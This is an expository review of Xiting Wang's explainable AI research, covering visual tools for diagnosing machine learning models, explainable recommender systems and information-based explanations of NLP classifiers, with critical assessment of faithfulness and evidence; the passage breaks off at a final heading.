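# Xiting Wang's explainable AI research and its bearing on trustworthy AI

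## Xiting Wang's career and early visual tools for text and machine learning

Xiting Wang is a computer scientist at Renmin University of China who works on explainable AI, methods that tell people why a model gave an output or how it works inside. Wang took a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2017 and moved to Renmin around 2023. By October 2022 Wang was a principal researcher at Microsoft, and the programme of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Workshop* (2022) lists Wang as one of the event's chairs and as chair of its session on interpretability and psychology. The organisers hoped to ask psychologists why people need more transparent models and how best to show them what happens inside one. Wang's earliest work was in visual analytics, which combines interactive graphics with computation to help people analyse data or models.

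### Some terms, and a restaurant review

A classifier might receive the review "The soup was cold but the staff were lovely" and output "positive" or "negative". If the classifier is a neural network, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from its input and passes it to the next layer. Nobody chose these numbers, and a person can't interpret them just by looking.

If a review classifier outputs "positive", a feature attribution explains this by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. "Lovely" might get a high positive score, "cold" a negative one, and "the" a score near zero. Scores computed for a classifier that has already been trained are a post-hoc explanation. A self-explaining model instead makes its prediction through the explanation it shows. For example, it might first select a rule, such as "praise for the staff means a positive review", and then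 derive its answer from that rule alone.

Explanations can fail on faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model actually computes, or on readability, which is how easily a person can understand them. Suppose most training reviews with the word "but" were positive, and the classifier's answer depends on that word. An explanation that highlights "lovely" would be very readable but wrong. Almost no one could understand a printout of every hidden state, even though it would be perfectly faithful.

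### Topics that a person can inspect and correct

The first publication in Xiting Wang's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is the 2013 paper "Mining evolutionary multi-branch trees from text streams", written with Shixia Liu, Yangqiu Song and Baining Guo. A text stream is a collection that keeps growing, such as the news. Nobody can read all of it, so the idea is to sort it into a tree of topics, with broad topics near the root and narrower ones below. In a multi-branch tree, a topic can have any number of subtopics. For example, "service" in restaurant reviews could split directly into waiting times, staff, bookings and the bill, where a binary tree would force an artificial sequence of two-way splits. The tree is "evolutionary" because it changes as new text comes in. The tree that best fits this week's documents may look nothing like last week's, so a person using it to follow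 events would lose their place. The same four researchers returned to evolving trees in a 2015 journal paper.

TopicPanorama, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2014 and extended in 2016, analyzes topics from several sources together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* as a tool for business professionals who do not know machine learning. The system extracts a graph of topics from each source, then matches the graphs, so that a topic common to two companies appears as one node with a small pie chart on it. Because some matches will be wrong, the system attaches an uncertainty to each, and the user can check the doubtful ones first and undo any that are wrong. These corrections update the matching model through metric learning, which adjusts how it measures similarity between topics, and through feature selection.

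In one example, a public relations manager interested in games looked at topics about Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. She switched on the uncertainty marks and found two bad matches, both linking Microsoft's Xbox games to Yahoo's sport games. When she undid one, the system corrected both and matched Google's sport games with Yahoo's. The design is attractive because the model can apply a person's small correction to other matches. However, this is a single episode that the system's own developers chose to report, and it doesn't show how often a correction spreads to places where it does harm.

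### Understanding, diagnosis and refinement

The 2017 survey, which Wang co-wrote while still at Tsinghua, divides the analysis of models into three tasks. Understanding means finding out why models behave as they do and why they differ. Diagnosis means finding out why a training run fails to converge or performs badly. Refinement means using what an expert has learned to improve the model.

Much of the work on understanding models that Liu and colleagues review visualizes hidden states. One technique draws each test example as a point, using dimension reduction to reduce its hidden state, which may have hundreds of numbers, to two coordinates. Examples with similar hidden states land close together. The classes are mixed together before training and separate after it, which is evidence that the network has learned representations useful for telling them apart. Many misclassified examples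 are outliers that sit among points of another class, such as a handwritten 3 that looks like a 5. These scatterplots don't show how the network's parts connect. Other tools draw the network itself, but the drawing becomes unreadable beyond a few dozen neurons. CNNVis, a tool for image networks with thousands of neurons and millions of connections, avoids this problem by clustering layers and neurons and drawing one representative of each cluster.

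Diagnosis tools mostly start from the model's scores. If the restaurant classifier labels a good review negative, the mistake is easier to fix when its confidence was 51% than when it was 99%. The refinement tools the survey describes let users relabel or select training examples, or merge and split topics. With one of them, a user picked 43 training samples by eye from the core and branch ends of a tree-shaped layout of images, and the resulting classifier had 97.43% accuracy.

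A later survey, *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020), instead sorts techniques by whether they apply before, during or after model building. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023) still uses the three tasks of understanding, diagnosis and refinement. It treats the first two as the usual prerequisites for refinement and reports that researchers now want tools that also support refinement.

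Two passages in the 2017 survey bear on Wang's later work. In the first, Liu and colleagues call for models that can explain their own rationale, and say the difficulty is designing an explanation mechanism "tightly integrated into the machine learning model". This is close to a definition of a self-explaining model. In the second, they warn that the experts who refine a model can introduce errors. If the display misleads them, their feedback will damage the model, and if they can view and refine results on many test samples, they may end up fitting the model to those samples.

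### Diagnosing tree boosting

*Visual Diagnosis of Tree Boosting Methods* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), which Wang co-wrote after moving to Microsoft, presents BOOSTVis, one such tool for tree boosting. The method was then winning most data science competitions. A decision tree sorts an example by a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. Tree boosting trains hundreds or thousands of small trees one after another, with later trees concentrating on the mistakes of earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Each tree is easy to read, but it is hard to follow hundreds of them together and keep track of their order, which also matters.

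The team first interviewed eight experts: four developers of Microsoft's boosting program LightGBM, the creator of the rival program XGBoost, and three Microsoft researchers who used boosting for face detection. It also went through 129 blog posts about competitions on the website Kaggle. The resulting tool has four linked views.

The class view starts from a confusion matrix, the standard table that sets actual classes against predicted ones. BOOSTVis turns each column into a stacked bar and joins the bars across training iterations, so that every predicted class becomes a horizontal stripe. Solid colour marks correct predictions and hatching marks wrong ones. As the model improves, the hatched part gets thinner. To point the analyst to the moments when something changes, the tool also cuts the training run into segments. It writes the confusion matrix at iteration $l$ as a vector $x(l)$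 and gives a segment from $a$ to $b$ the cost

$$\mathrm{cost}(a,b)=\sum_{l=a}^{b}\lVert x(l)-\mu_{ab}\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_{ab}$ is the average vector in the segment. Dynamic programming then finds the division into $k$ segments with the lowest total cost. Short segments mean that performance was changing fast.

The instance view is a scatterplot of the examples, placed by their prediction scores. The classifier view groups the trees by shape and shows one representative of each group. The thickness of each branch shows how many examples pass along it. To compare two trees, the tool matches their nodes and adds up the differences. It only matches nodes at most one level apart, because the experts cared about a node's level and because this restriction makes the calculation feasible. The feature view ranks features by how well they separate a chosen group of examples from the rest.

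Both case studies used a Kaggle contest in which competitors had to sort products of the Otto Group, a German retailer, into nine categories. The data held 206,246 products and 93 numerical features whose meaning the organisers had disguised. The contest's measure was

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} y_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to product $i$ being in class $j$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

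In the first study, the LightGBM developers explored freely and saw at once that most errors were products wrongly assigned to one class, coloured orange, and that many of these belonged to the green class. A class that the model handled well had one dominant feature that set it apart, whereas orange and green had none and shared some of their important features. A developer then opened the 551st tree for the orange class and found that it sent most examples to a single leaf, where it changed their score by only 0.00015, compared with more than 0.01 at other leaves. The thresholds along that path were oddly high because LightGBM favoured the highest available value whenever it found no good threshold, which the developer called "an issue I haven't noticed before".

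Liu and colleagues also compared LightGBM with XGBoost and saw that XGBoost grew larger trees early and converged faster. They add that this stronger fitting may hurt performance on new data. They cite validation losses of 0.45330 for XGBoost and 0.45269 for LightGBM as confirmation, but a difference of 0.0006 between two single runs is weak evidence.

In the second study, the team trained 35 models with different tree depths and learning rates, then asked two experts to use BOOSTVis to improve the best one, which was still mediocre.

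| Change to the model | Loss afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, best of 35 | 0.45467 | |
| Limit the number of leaves instead of the depth | 0.44568 | 0.00899 |
| Add four combined features | 0.44379 | 0.00189 |
| Give each tree a random subset of features | 0.43777 | 0.00602 |

Each step began with something visible on the screen. The orange and green products stayed mixed even at the leaves, so one expert reasoned that the trees needed to test more features before they stopped. The top levels of the first three trees used nearly the same features, which suggested that the model was too rigid to generalise well and led to the use of random subsets. A fourth idea failed to improve accuracy when the team removed nine outliers picked out by the experts and retrained the model. One expert remarked that boosting is robust to such outliers.

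The final loss beat the contest's best single boosting model, at 0.43902. In terms of probability, the typical value the model gave to the right category (the geometric mean) rose from about 63.5% to 64.5%. This gain is small in practice, although margins of this size can decide competitions.

### What a handful of experts can show

The discovery about thresholds is the best evidence for BOOSTVis. The expert who made it had helped write LightGBM but had not noticed the behaviour until the tree was on the screen. One case is enough to show that a tool can reveal a real and unknown fact, and an expert is better able than a novice to tell that the fact is new. Case studies also reveal practical faults. Most experts needed between a few minutes and a dozen to learn how the views were linked, and one found the link between two displays only by accidentally clicking on a stripe.

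It is unclear how much BOOSTVis contributed to the better score, because nobody gave the same experts the same model without it. One of the two experts had written 60% of the contributions to LightGBM's code and might have suggested a leaf limit and random feature subsets from habit. These two changes account for almost nine tenths of the improvement. The original search over 35 models had varied neither, and a wider automatic search might well have found both without any visualization. The four combined features, which relied most on the visual comparison of features, brought the smallest gain. The comparison with the contest is also loose, since the contest dates from 2015 and LightGBM had been public for only a few months when the team wrote the paper.

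The experts who tried the tool came from the group whose wishes had shaped it, so their approval shows that it met their needs but is little evidence that it would meet an ordinary analyst's. Liu and colleagues left a formal user study to future work. A study that would settle the question would give comparable analysts the same poor model, have half of them use the tool and half their usual methods, and compare the resulting models on data that none of them had seen. Using unseen data would address the 2017 warning about overfitting, which applies here because the experts tried four ways of combining one pair of features and kept whichever scored best.

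Other researchers took up the approach. *VisRuler* (2021), which presents a later tool for extracting rules from tree models, lists BOOSTVis first among the systems for diagnosing boosting, alongside a successor with a redesigned temporal confusion matrix that follows individual examples. This adoption suggests that specialists found the design sensible, but it doesn't show how much the design helps an analyst.

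Visualizations of tree boosting are mostly faithful to the model because the trees they display are the ones that compute the score. The main risks lie in the summaries around those trees, such as the scatterplot and the choice of a representative tree. A neural network that classifies reviews has no such readable part to display, so DeepNLPVis, a visual tool for text classifiers that Wang later co-developed, first had to compute something to draw. An expert who finds the resulting picture convincing cannot tell by looking at it whether it matches the network's computation.

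## Explaining why an item is recommended

From 2018 Wang also worked on recommender systems, the programs that choose which products, restaurants or news stories to show a person. Their explanations are for shoppers and diners rather than experts using linked views. An ordinary recommender computes a function $f(u,v)=r$, where $r$ is the rating it expects user $u$ to give item $v$, and shows the user only the items with the highest predicted ratings. DataFunSummit's *Explainable Recommendation*, a condensed write-up of a lecture by Wang, compares explanations to the reasons a friend gives when suggesting a restaurant, such as that it is popular, serves a certain good dish or is close by. An explainable recommender either uses a function that people can interpret or gives a reason alongside the predicted rating.

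*Personalized Recommendation Systems*, which Wang co-wrote with Xie, Lian and others, predicts that explanations will make a system more transparent and users more willing to choose what it recommends. These aims can conflict. If a system ranks a restaurant first because people across the city click on it, telling a user "You liked three other noodle bars" might persuade them to go, but it would hide the actual reason for the ranking.

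### Explaining an existing recommender

In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Explainable Recommendation* (2018), Wang, Chen and colleagues set out to explain any recommender without looking inside it, so their explanations are post-hoc. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. According to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021), the framework has two agents. One produces an explanation, and the other predicts the rating from that explanation.

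In the version Wang and colleagues built, the first agent selects sentences. A neural network gives every possible selection a probability based on which sentences this user is likely to care about. Recurrent units carry information from one choice to the next, so the second sentence chosen can depend on the first.

The agents' reward has two parts. The first is the framework's measure of faithfulness, which is higher when the predicted rating is closer to the recommender's. The second is higher when the explanation is well presented, for example consistent and concise. Suppose the recommender predicts that a user will give a noodle bar 4.5 stars. "The hand-pulled noodles are superb" lets the predicting agent infer a high rating, while "We went on a Tuesday" gives it no useful information. The developer can put more weight on presentation if the application needs it, but with too much weight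 on presentation, the agent could pick the same short, pleasant sentence regardless of the recommender's rating.

Offline tests covered recommenders based on deep learning and on collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Human judges found the explanations significantly more useful than those of the baselines. Xie and colleagues call the framework "a preliminary effort".

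I think the faithfulness part of the reward is weaker than it looks, because a sentence can reveal the score without explaining what caused it. For example, any glowing sentence lets the predicting agent infer a high rating. Collaborative filtering usually doesn't use review text, so the noodles can't be what raised the score. They may well be why similar people liked the restaurant, which is useful to know, but that is a fact about the customers rather than about how the model produced the score.

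### Reasons from a hierarchy of concepts

In *Explainable Recommendation through Attentive Multi-View Learning* (2019), Gao, Wang and colleagues built explanations into their recommender model, DEAML. The model starts from a tree of named features in which beef is under meat and meat is under food. To build the tree, they took the 2,000 concepts that reviewers mentioned most, kept the 500 that correlated best with ratings, and arranged them using the Microsoft Concept Graph, a database of 85 million "is a" relations.

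The model first estimates how much a user cares about each feature. Counting mentions is a poor guide, since someone who loves meat may write about beef and pork and never use the word "meat". DEAML therefore passes interest up the tree:

$$\tilde{x}_{l}=\alpha_{ll}\,x_{l}+\sum_{c}\alpha_{lc}\,\tilde{x}_{c}.$$

Here $x_l$ is the user's observed interest in feature $l$, $\tilde{x}_l$ is the corrected interest, and the sum runs over the features directly below $l$. The $\alpha$ values are attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The network learns to set them for each user. The same procedure estimates how good each restaurant is on each feature.

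Each level $h$ of the tree then produces its own rating $\hat{r}_h$, and training penalises differences between the ratings of neighbouring levels. A second set of attention weights, $w_h$, combines them into the final rating $\hat{r}=\sum_h w_h\hat{r}_h$. To explain this rating, DEAML scores each feature by multiplying the user's interest in it, the restaurant's quality on it and the weight of its level. It picks the three features with the highest total score, never taking both a feature and one of its ancestors, and inserts them into the template "You might be interested in [features], on which this item performs well".

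Gao and colleagues tested accuracy on Amazon reviews of toys, Amazon reviews of digital music, and Yelp reviews of restaurants in Phoenix, with 64,706 to 212,922 reviews per dataset. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures how many stars the predictions are off by, so lower is better.

| Method | Toys | Music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFM, which also gives features as reasons | 0.9534 | 0.9696 | 1.2019 |
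| SVD++, which uses only ratings | 0.9071 | 0.9211 | 1.1561 |
| NARRE, a neural network that reads reviews | 0.9084 | 0.9209 | 1.1348 |
| DEAML with equal weights for all levels | 0.9062 | 0.9190 | 1.1343 |
| DEAML | 0.9040 | 0.9118 | 1.1333 |

DEAML beats EFM by 5 to 6%, but it beats the best rival on each dataset by only 0.1 to 1%. That is still a good result for explainability, because people usually worry that readable models predict worse.

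For the user study, the team recruited 20 people who had each written at least 15 Yelp reviews and showed them explanations for 100 restaurants they had not visited. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each explanation helped them decide whether to go. DEAML averaged 3.63, EFM 3.16 and the bare statement "People also viewed this item" 1.41. EFM used the same sentence template as DEAML, so the gap between them comes from the choice of features. EFM often chose overlapping ones, such as food and cheese. The study had no control with plausible features picked at random, so it is hard to tell how close to 3.63 any three sensible words about a restaurant would have scored.

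### Attention weights as reasons

DEAML's explanations depend partly on attention weights, and whether such weights explain anything is disputed. Critics object that a weight shows how much of something a network mixes in at one point but not what the network then does with it, and that quite different weights can lead to the same output. DEAML illustrates the second problem because its training pushes the levels to agree. If they agreed perfectly, the weighted average would be the same for every choice of $w_h$. The weights would then have no effect on the rating but would still help decide whether the user reads "seafood" or "shrimp". In the table, replacing the learned weights with equal ones worsens the result on Yelp by only 0.001.

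One can reply that the weights are part of the computation, since the final rating is a weighted sum of the $\hat{r}_h$. Each $\hat{r}_h$ comes from a level of named features, so $w_h$ is easier to interpret than an attention weight on an opaque hidden state. The model may still rely on its weights even if another set would have worked equally well. One could test this for a given recommendation by changing the weights in the trained model and checking whether the rating changes.

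The reply works for the levels but not for individual features, so DEAML is only partly a self-explaining model. At each level, 32 numbers describe a user, and half of them are "implicit factors" that affect the rating but have no names and never appear in an explanation. The feature scores also don't add up to the rating.

*Towards Explainable Collaborative Filtering with Taste Clusters Learning* (2023), with Yuntao Du as first author, is the most recent paper on explaining recommendations in Wang's dblp entry. It presents a model that assigns each user and item to a few "taste clusters" and describes each cluster with tags. The model bases its predictions on the clusters that a user and an item share, so the clusters it shows are also the ones it uses. The tags only summarize a cluster, however, and may not fit every item in it.

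### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Nike, produces, Acalme Sneaker). With users and their purchases added, a chain of triplets can connect a person to a product. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, give this example:

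Bob → *purchased* → Revolution 5 Running Shoe → *produced by* → Nike → *produces* → Acalme Sneaker

Their model, ADAC, starts at Bob and chooses one outgoing link at a time, for at most three steps. It recommends whatever it stops at and gives the path as the explanation. Good paths are hard to find. With up to 250 links to choose from at each step, there can be over 15 million routes from one user. The basic reward is 1 if the route ends at something the user bought and 0 otherwise, so a program that starts by choosing links at random rarely gets a reward.

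Zhao and colleagues therefore give it demonstrations, which are example paths that take little effort to collect but are imperfect. One method deletes the direct link between a user and a purchase and computes the shortest remaining path. Another samples paths that fit one to three patterns written by hand, such as user–item–user–item ("people who bought what you bought also bought this"). The team also tried keeping paths in which most entities appear in the user's reviews.

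Copying the demonstrations outright would copy their flaws. ADAC instead trains two discriminators, networks that try to tell its paths from the demonstrations, one by looking at single steps and the other at the overall pattern. The model earns a reward for fooling them:

$$R_t=\alpha_p R_{p,t}+\alpha_m R_{m,t}+(1-\alpha_p-\alpha_m)R_{e,t}.$$

$R_{p,t}$ and $R_{m,t}$ are the rewards from the step and pattern discriminators, and $R_{e,t}$ is the reward for reaching a real purchase. The team set $\alpha_m$ to 0.01 and $\alpha_p$ to 0.006 or less. Another network, the critic, estimates how much each step contributed to the reward, most of which arrives at the end.

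The tests used Amazon purchases of beauty products, clothing and phone accessories, with 22,363 to 39,387 users per category. On beauty products, 16.0% of users had at least one correct item among their ten recommendations from ADAC, compared with 15.0% for the best baseline, an actor-critic model without the discriminators. ADAC's average gain in accuracy across the datasets was 6.3%. The team scored explanations by checking how many of the entities on a path matched distinctive words in the user's review of the item, and ADAC's average gain on this measure was 9.3%.

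The choice of demonstrations mattered a good deal, as the clothing results show. PGPR is an earlier path-finding model that learns without demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Path entities that match the review | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None (PGPR) | 9.9% | 0.72% |
| Shortest paths | 10.7% | 0.76% |
| Paths that fit the user's reviews | 12.0% | 0.77% |
| User–item–user–item | 10.6% | 0.88% |
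| User–word–user–item | 15.2% | 0.45% |

The word-based pattern produced the best explanations by this measure but by far the worst recommendations. The measure favours this pattern because a path that runs through review words has more chances to match them. ADAC could also find types of path that were not in its examples. Given only user–item–user–item paths for beauty products, it also found one that linked a user's earlier purchase to a perfume through the words "sweet" and "perfume".

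Zhao and colleagues argue that paths faithfully reflect how the model works. This is true in the sense that the model followed that path to the sneaker, but the path doesn't show why the network selected the link to Nike over the shoe's other links. That choice depends on learned lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. *Multi-level Recommendation Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to reasoning at several levels of the graph.

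### Convincing reasons and true ones

*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes effectiveness (whether an explanation helps users decide better or faster) from transparency (whether it reveals how the model works). The DEAML user study measured something close to effectiveness. ADAC's review-matching score measures why the customer liked the product, which may not be why the model recommended it. Attractive but false explanations could still do well on both measures.

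Companies have a reason to care more about how attractive an explanation is. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Piscopo, Inel and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2022 keynote in which Wang said that explanations can raise clicks by as much as 40%. Wang also described training a language model on Wikipedia, then on advertising copy written by people, and finally with reinforcement learning, which can optimise clicks directly. A reward for clicks does not measure whether an explanation reflects how the recommender actually chose the item.

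An explanation can still be both persuasive and true, and researchers can measure the two separately. At the same workshop, Gustavo Penha presented a study of voice shopping in which explanations helped people decide and understand the system but did not persuade them to buy. A team working with the Chinese delivery company Meituan proposed testing faithfulness by training a second model to predict recommendations from the explanation tags alone. This test resembles the predicting agent of 2018 and has the same weakness. Another group presented counterfactual explanations, which test causes more directly by showing how the recommendations would change without part of the user's history. For Bob, one would delete the running shoe and see whether the system still recommends the sneaker.

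In the keynote, Wang advised developers to check faithfulness first for post-hoc explanations and accuracy first for self-explaining models. This is sensible if built-in explanations are faithful by construction, but DEAML's unnamed factors are a reason to check faithfulness in self-explaining models too. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) warns that people may lose confidence in a system that gives them misleading reasons.

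### What language models changed

Before 2015, most explanations were filled-in templates like DEAML's. Free-text explanations are more varied and personal, and Wang helped develop them early on. In *Co-Attentive Multi-Task Learning for Explainable Recommendation* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict ratings and write explanations, so that what it learned from each task could help with the other. *Towards Explainable Conversational Recommendation* (2020), also by Chen, Wang and colleagues, added conversation, in which the user's feedback improved both the recommendations and the explanations over several turns. Sharing information between the tasks makes the text and rating more likely to agree, but the model still doesn't use the text to produce the rating.

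In the condensed version of DataFunTalk's *Explainable Recommendation*, Wang's lecture ends with three open problems. Generated text needs fact-checking because a fluent sentence may include praise for a dish the restaurant doesn't serve. Many applications have few or no good explanations for training. Evaluation still relies on subjective user studies because reliable offline measures are lacking.

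Large language models have eased the shortage of examples, since they can write a passable explanation from a prompt. They now do some of the judging too. *Explainable Recommendation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2025) has a language model score each explanation from 1 to 3 for informativeness and for persuasiveness, which its prompt defines as making the user want to buy the item. This is much cheaper than recruiting 20 Yelp reviewers, but the scores are reliable only to the extent that the model imitates a customer well. *Enhancing Recommendation Explanations through User-Centric Refinement* (2025) uses language-model agents to plan, make and review corrections to explanations, with factuality as one of the goals.

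The research has been less consistent about making explanations faithful to the recommender. *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information* (2024) rewards an explanation for how much it reveals about the predicted rating or the item's features. By contrast, *Shielded RecRL* (2026) rewards explanations for being close to 40 words long, using keywords that match the user's interests, and having complete, properly punctuated sentences. An explanation could therefore receive the full reward without any connection to why the recommender chose the item.

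*Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025) describes a system that first makes its recommendation by reasoning over a knowledge graph and then has a language model write the explanation. The explanation can be checked against the path the system followed through the graph. If the explanation mentions Nike but the path doesn't include it, a simple program can catch the error before the user reads it.

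## Explaining how text classifiers reach their answers

A neural network that classifies text produces hidden states, which people can't read as they can a recommender's path through a knowledge graph. In *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (natural language processing), Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how much information about each input word a hidden state retains. Many earlier methods used gradients, which show how strongly a small change to a word changes the state. Guan and colleagues object that a layer can have large gradients simply because its parameters are large, which makes layers hard to compare.

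### How much noise a word can take

Their measure rests on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an input sentence $X$ and a hidden state $S$,

$$MI(X;S)=H(X)-H(X|S).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the sentence before the state is known, and $H(X|S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. $H(X)$ is the same for every layer, so it is enough to estimate $H(X|S)$, the information the layer has discarded. Calculating this exactly isn't feasible because it would require working out which other sentences could have produced the same state.

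Guan and colleagues approximate it with noise. A network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of $K$ numbers. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to the embedding of word $i$, and looks for the most noise that leaves the hidden state $s$ nearly unchanged. It does this by minimising

$$L(\sigma)=E\lVert\Phi(\tilde{x})-s\rVert^2-\lambda\sum_i H(\tilde{X}_i|s),$$

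where $\Phi(\tilde{x})$ is the state computed from the noisy sentence. The first term penalises noise that changes the state, the second rewards noise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For Gaussian noise the entropy is

$$H(\tilde{X}_i|s)=\frac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e)+K\log\sigma_i.$$

In the sentence "It is very funny!", adding a lot of noise to the word "it" barely changes the state, so $\sigma$ for that word is large and the state has discarded most of the word's information. For "funny", $\sigma$ is small because even a little noise changes the state noticeably. Doubling $\sigma$ always adds $K\log 2$ of discarded information, which is 768 bits for embeddings of 768 numbers.

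Such figures depend on $\lambda$. If the layer were linear, each $\sigma_i$ at the minimum would be proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and inversely proportional to the size of the word's gradient. Quadrupling $\lambda$ would therefore double every $\sigma_i$ and add 768 bits per word to the information counted as discarded, although the network hadn't changed. The linear case also suggests that, within one layer, the method should rank words much as gradients do. Its main advantage is in comparing layers, because the version Guan and colleagues minimise divides the change in the state by the state's usual variance. A layer whose numbers are all ten times larger therefore gets the same score.

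The method also assumes that the words are independent, so that their uncertainties can be added. Suppose a state records only that a phrase was positive, and the phrase was equally likely to be "very good" or "not bad". The phrase has one bit of uncertainty, but each word also has one bit, so adding them gives two. The sum can never be less than the true uncertainty, so the assumption tends to overstate how much information a layer discards, especially when the meaning lies in a combination of words. Other popular methods of scoring words make the same assumption.

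### A reversed sequence and four models

Guan and colleagues wanted a task where they knew roughly what the network had to do, so they trained an LSTM, a network that reads words one at a time and carries its state forward, to reverse sequences of the symbols a, b, c and d. It reached 81.21% accuracy. To choose its next output, the network needs information about what it has just produced and where that occurs in the input. Their measure showed this pattern clearly. After the third symbol, b, went into the output half of the network, the last layer mainly held a, b and c from the input and c and b from the output.

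They compared three other methods. Gradients and a noise-based method borrowed from image recognition showed the same pattern less clearly, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network, showed no clear pattern. They judged the results by eye. The network gets almost a fifth of its answers wrong, so the way it reaches them may be messy, and the method that shows the clearest pattern might not be the most accurate.

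A more convincing test used an LSTM that classified film reviews. Each layer computes its states only from the layer before, so it can't contain more information about the sentence than that layer did, and a method that shows a rise is measuring something else. The measured information fell steadily from layer to layer, whereas gradients and relevance propagation gave no coherent trend.

Guan and colleagues then compared four networks, including a CNN, which detects short runs of words, and a Transformer, which uses attention to relate every word to every other. BERT is a Transformer that its developers had already pre-trained on a large body of text, while the other three models were trained from scratch. The table shows each model's accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and what each model retained of one sentence about a "rare bird" with enough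 charm to be memorable.

| Model | Accuracy | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | "Charm" and "memorable"; it dropped "to" and "it" early |
| LSTM | 84.9% | The first part of the sentence, without "memorable" |
| Transformer | 82.5% | Scattered words, with "to" treated much like "bird" |
| CNN | 82.0% | Short runs of consecutive words |

Guan and colleagues attribute BERT's success partly to discarding meaningless words in its early layers. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because pre-training could improve accuracy in other ways and the discarding could be a by-product. BERT also had a huge lead at judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task in which small words such as "to" matter. The measure is more useful for diagnosing a particular model. In a Transformer trained with a strong penalty on large parameters, the last layer kept only the word "rare". Halving the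 penalty brought back "charm", so the developers knew which way to adjust the penalty.

### Separating a concept from a word

A network that uses the word "tragic" may need only the fact that it is a negative adjective. Guan and colleagues represent such a concept $c$ by a set of words, taken from the same Microsoft Concept Graph that supplied DEAML's features. They then compare how well the state fits the actual word with how well it fits the words in the concept, each relative to random words:

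$$A_i=\log p(x_i|s)-E_{\text{random}}\log p(x'|s),$$
$$A_c=E_{c}\log p(x'|s)-E_{\text{random}}\log p(x'|s).$$

The difference $r_{i,c}=A_i-A_c$ is what remains of the word after removing the concept. If it is small, the state barely distinguishes "tragic" from other negative adjectives. For the word "unhappiness", $r_{i,c}$ fell in the later layers of all four models, and every model except the Transformer relied most on the concept "negative emotion".

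This is less informative than it seems. The random-word terms cancel, and putting in the Gaussian that the noise step fits gives

$$r_{i,c}=\frac{E_c\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared distance between the word's embedding and the embeddings of the concept's words, and it is the same for every layer. When $\sigma_i$ grows, $r$ shrinks by the same factor for every concept. The fall in $r$ therefore repeats the earlier finding that later layers keep less of each word, and the ranking of concepts depends on which words have similar embeddings. Unlike methods that find concept vectors in hidden states, this step doesn't look for a concept inside the layer itself.

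### DeepNLPVis

In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned the measure into a visual analytics tool called DeepNLPVis. They first surveyed 38 developers. Only 34% used tools designed for understanding models, and half had trouble working out why a model got particular examples wrong.

The tool adds noise to a word's hidden state at a given layer and records how the final prediction changes. This effect is more relevant to a developer than whether the layer stores the word, since later layers may not use it. The direction of the change indicates which of two classes the word supports. The tool also estimates how much information words have absorbed from each other, so it can show the model combining "a good movie" into a phrase.

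Whether each word supports or opposes the prediction is open to doubt. A simple classifier might put a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Random noise on any word would, on average, pull a confident score back towards 0.5, so even "terrible" would seem to support a confident positive prediction. BERT is much more complicated, but the directions would be worth checking by deleting words and seeing how the score changes.

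The corpus view has a confusion matrix and a map that arranges the examples by prediction score and similarity. For a single sample, the tool draws each word as a line running through the layers. The line is thicker where the word contributes more, and its colour shows the class it supports. The word views rank words by their contribution at each layer and group the contexts in which a word appears. For example, an expert saw BERT separate "looks like", which it associated with negative reviews, from the "like" in "if you like".

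The same expert then looked for the causes of errors in SST-2. BERT treated "dvd" as strongly negative because it appeared in 39 negative training sentences and only 14 positive ones. Two nearly identical phrases containing "superficial" had opposite labels. The expert corrected two labels, removed two misleading words and retrained the model, which then got eight formerly misclassified samples right. These samples came from the training data, so the repair might not carry over to new reviews.

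Next, the expert noticed that words such as "love" and "bad" contributed little in the last layers, and added a small trainable module there. Accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%. Li and colleagues call this test accuracy, but neither figure corresponds to a whole number of correct answers on the 1,821 test sentences. The figures do match 813 and 819 correct answers on the 872 validation sentences, so the gain was probably six sentences, which could easily be chance.

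In a news dataset, BERT had classified a story about Google's stock market flotation as science and technology instead of business, and the tool traced the error to the word "google". This explanation was useful because a person could understand the cause and check it against the training data. The experts needed about 25 minutes to learn the tool, and they warned that its diagram would become cluttered for texts with hundreds of words.

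### A few explanations for a whole model

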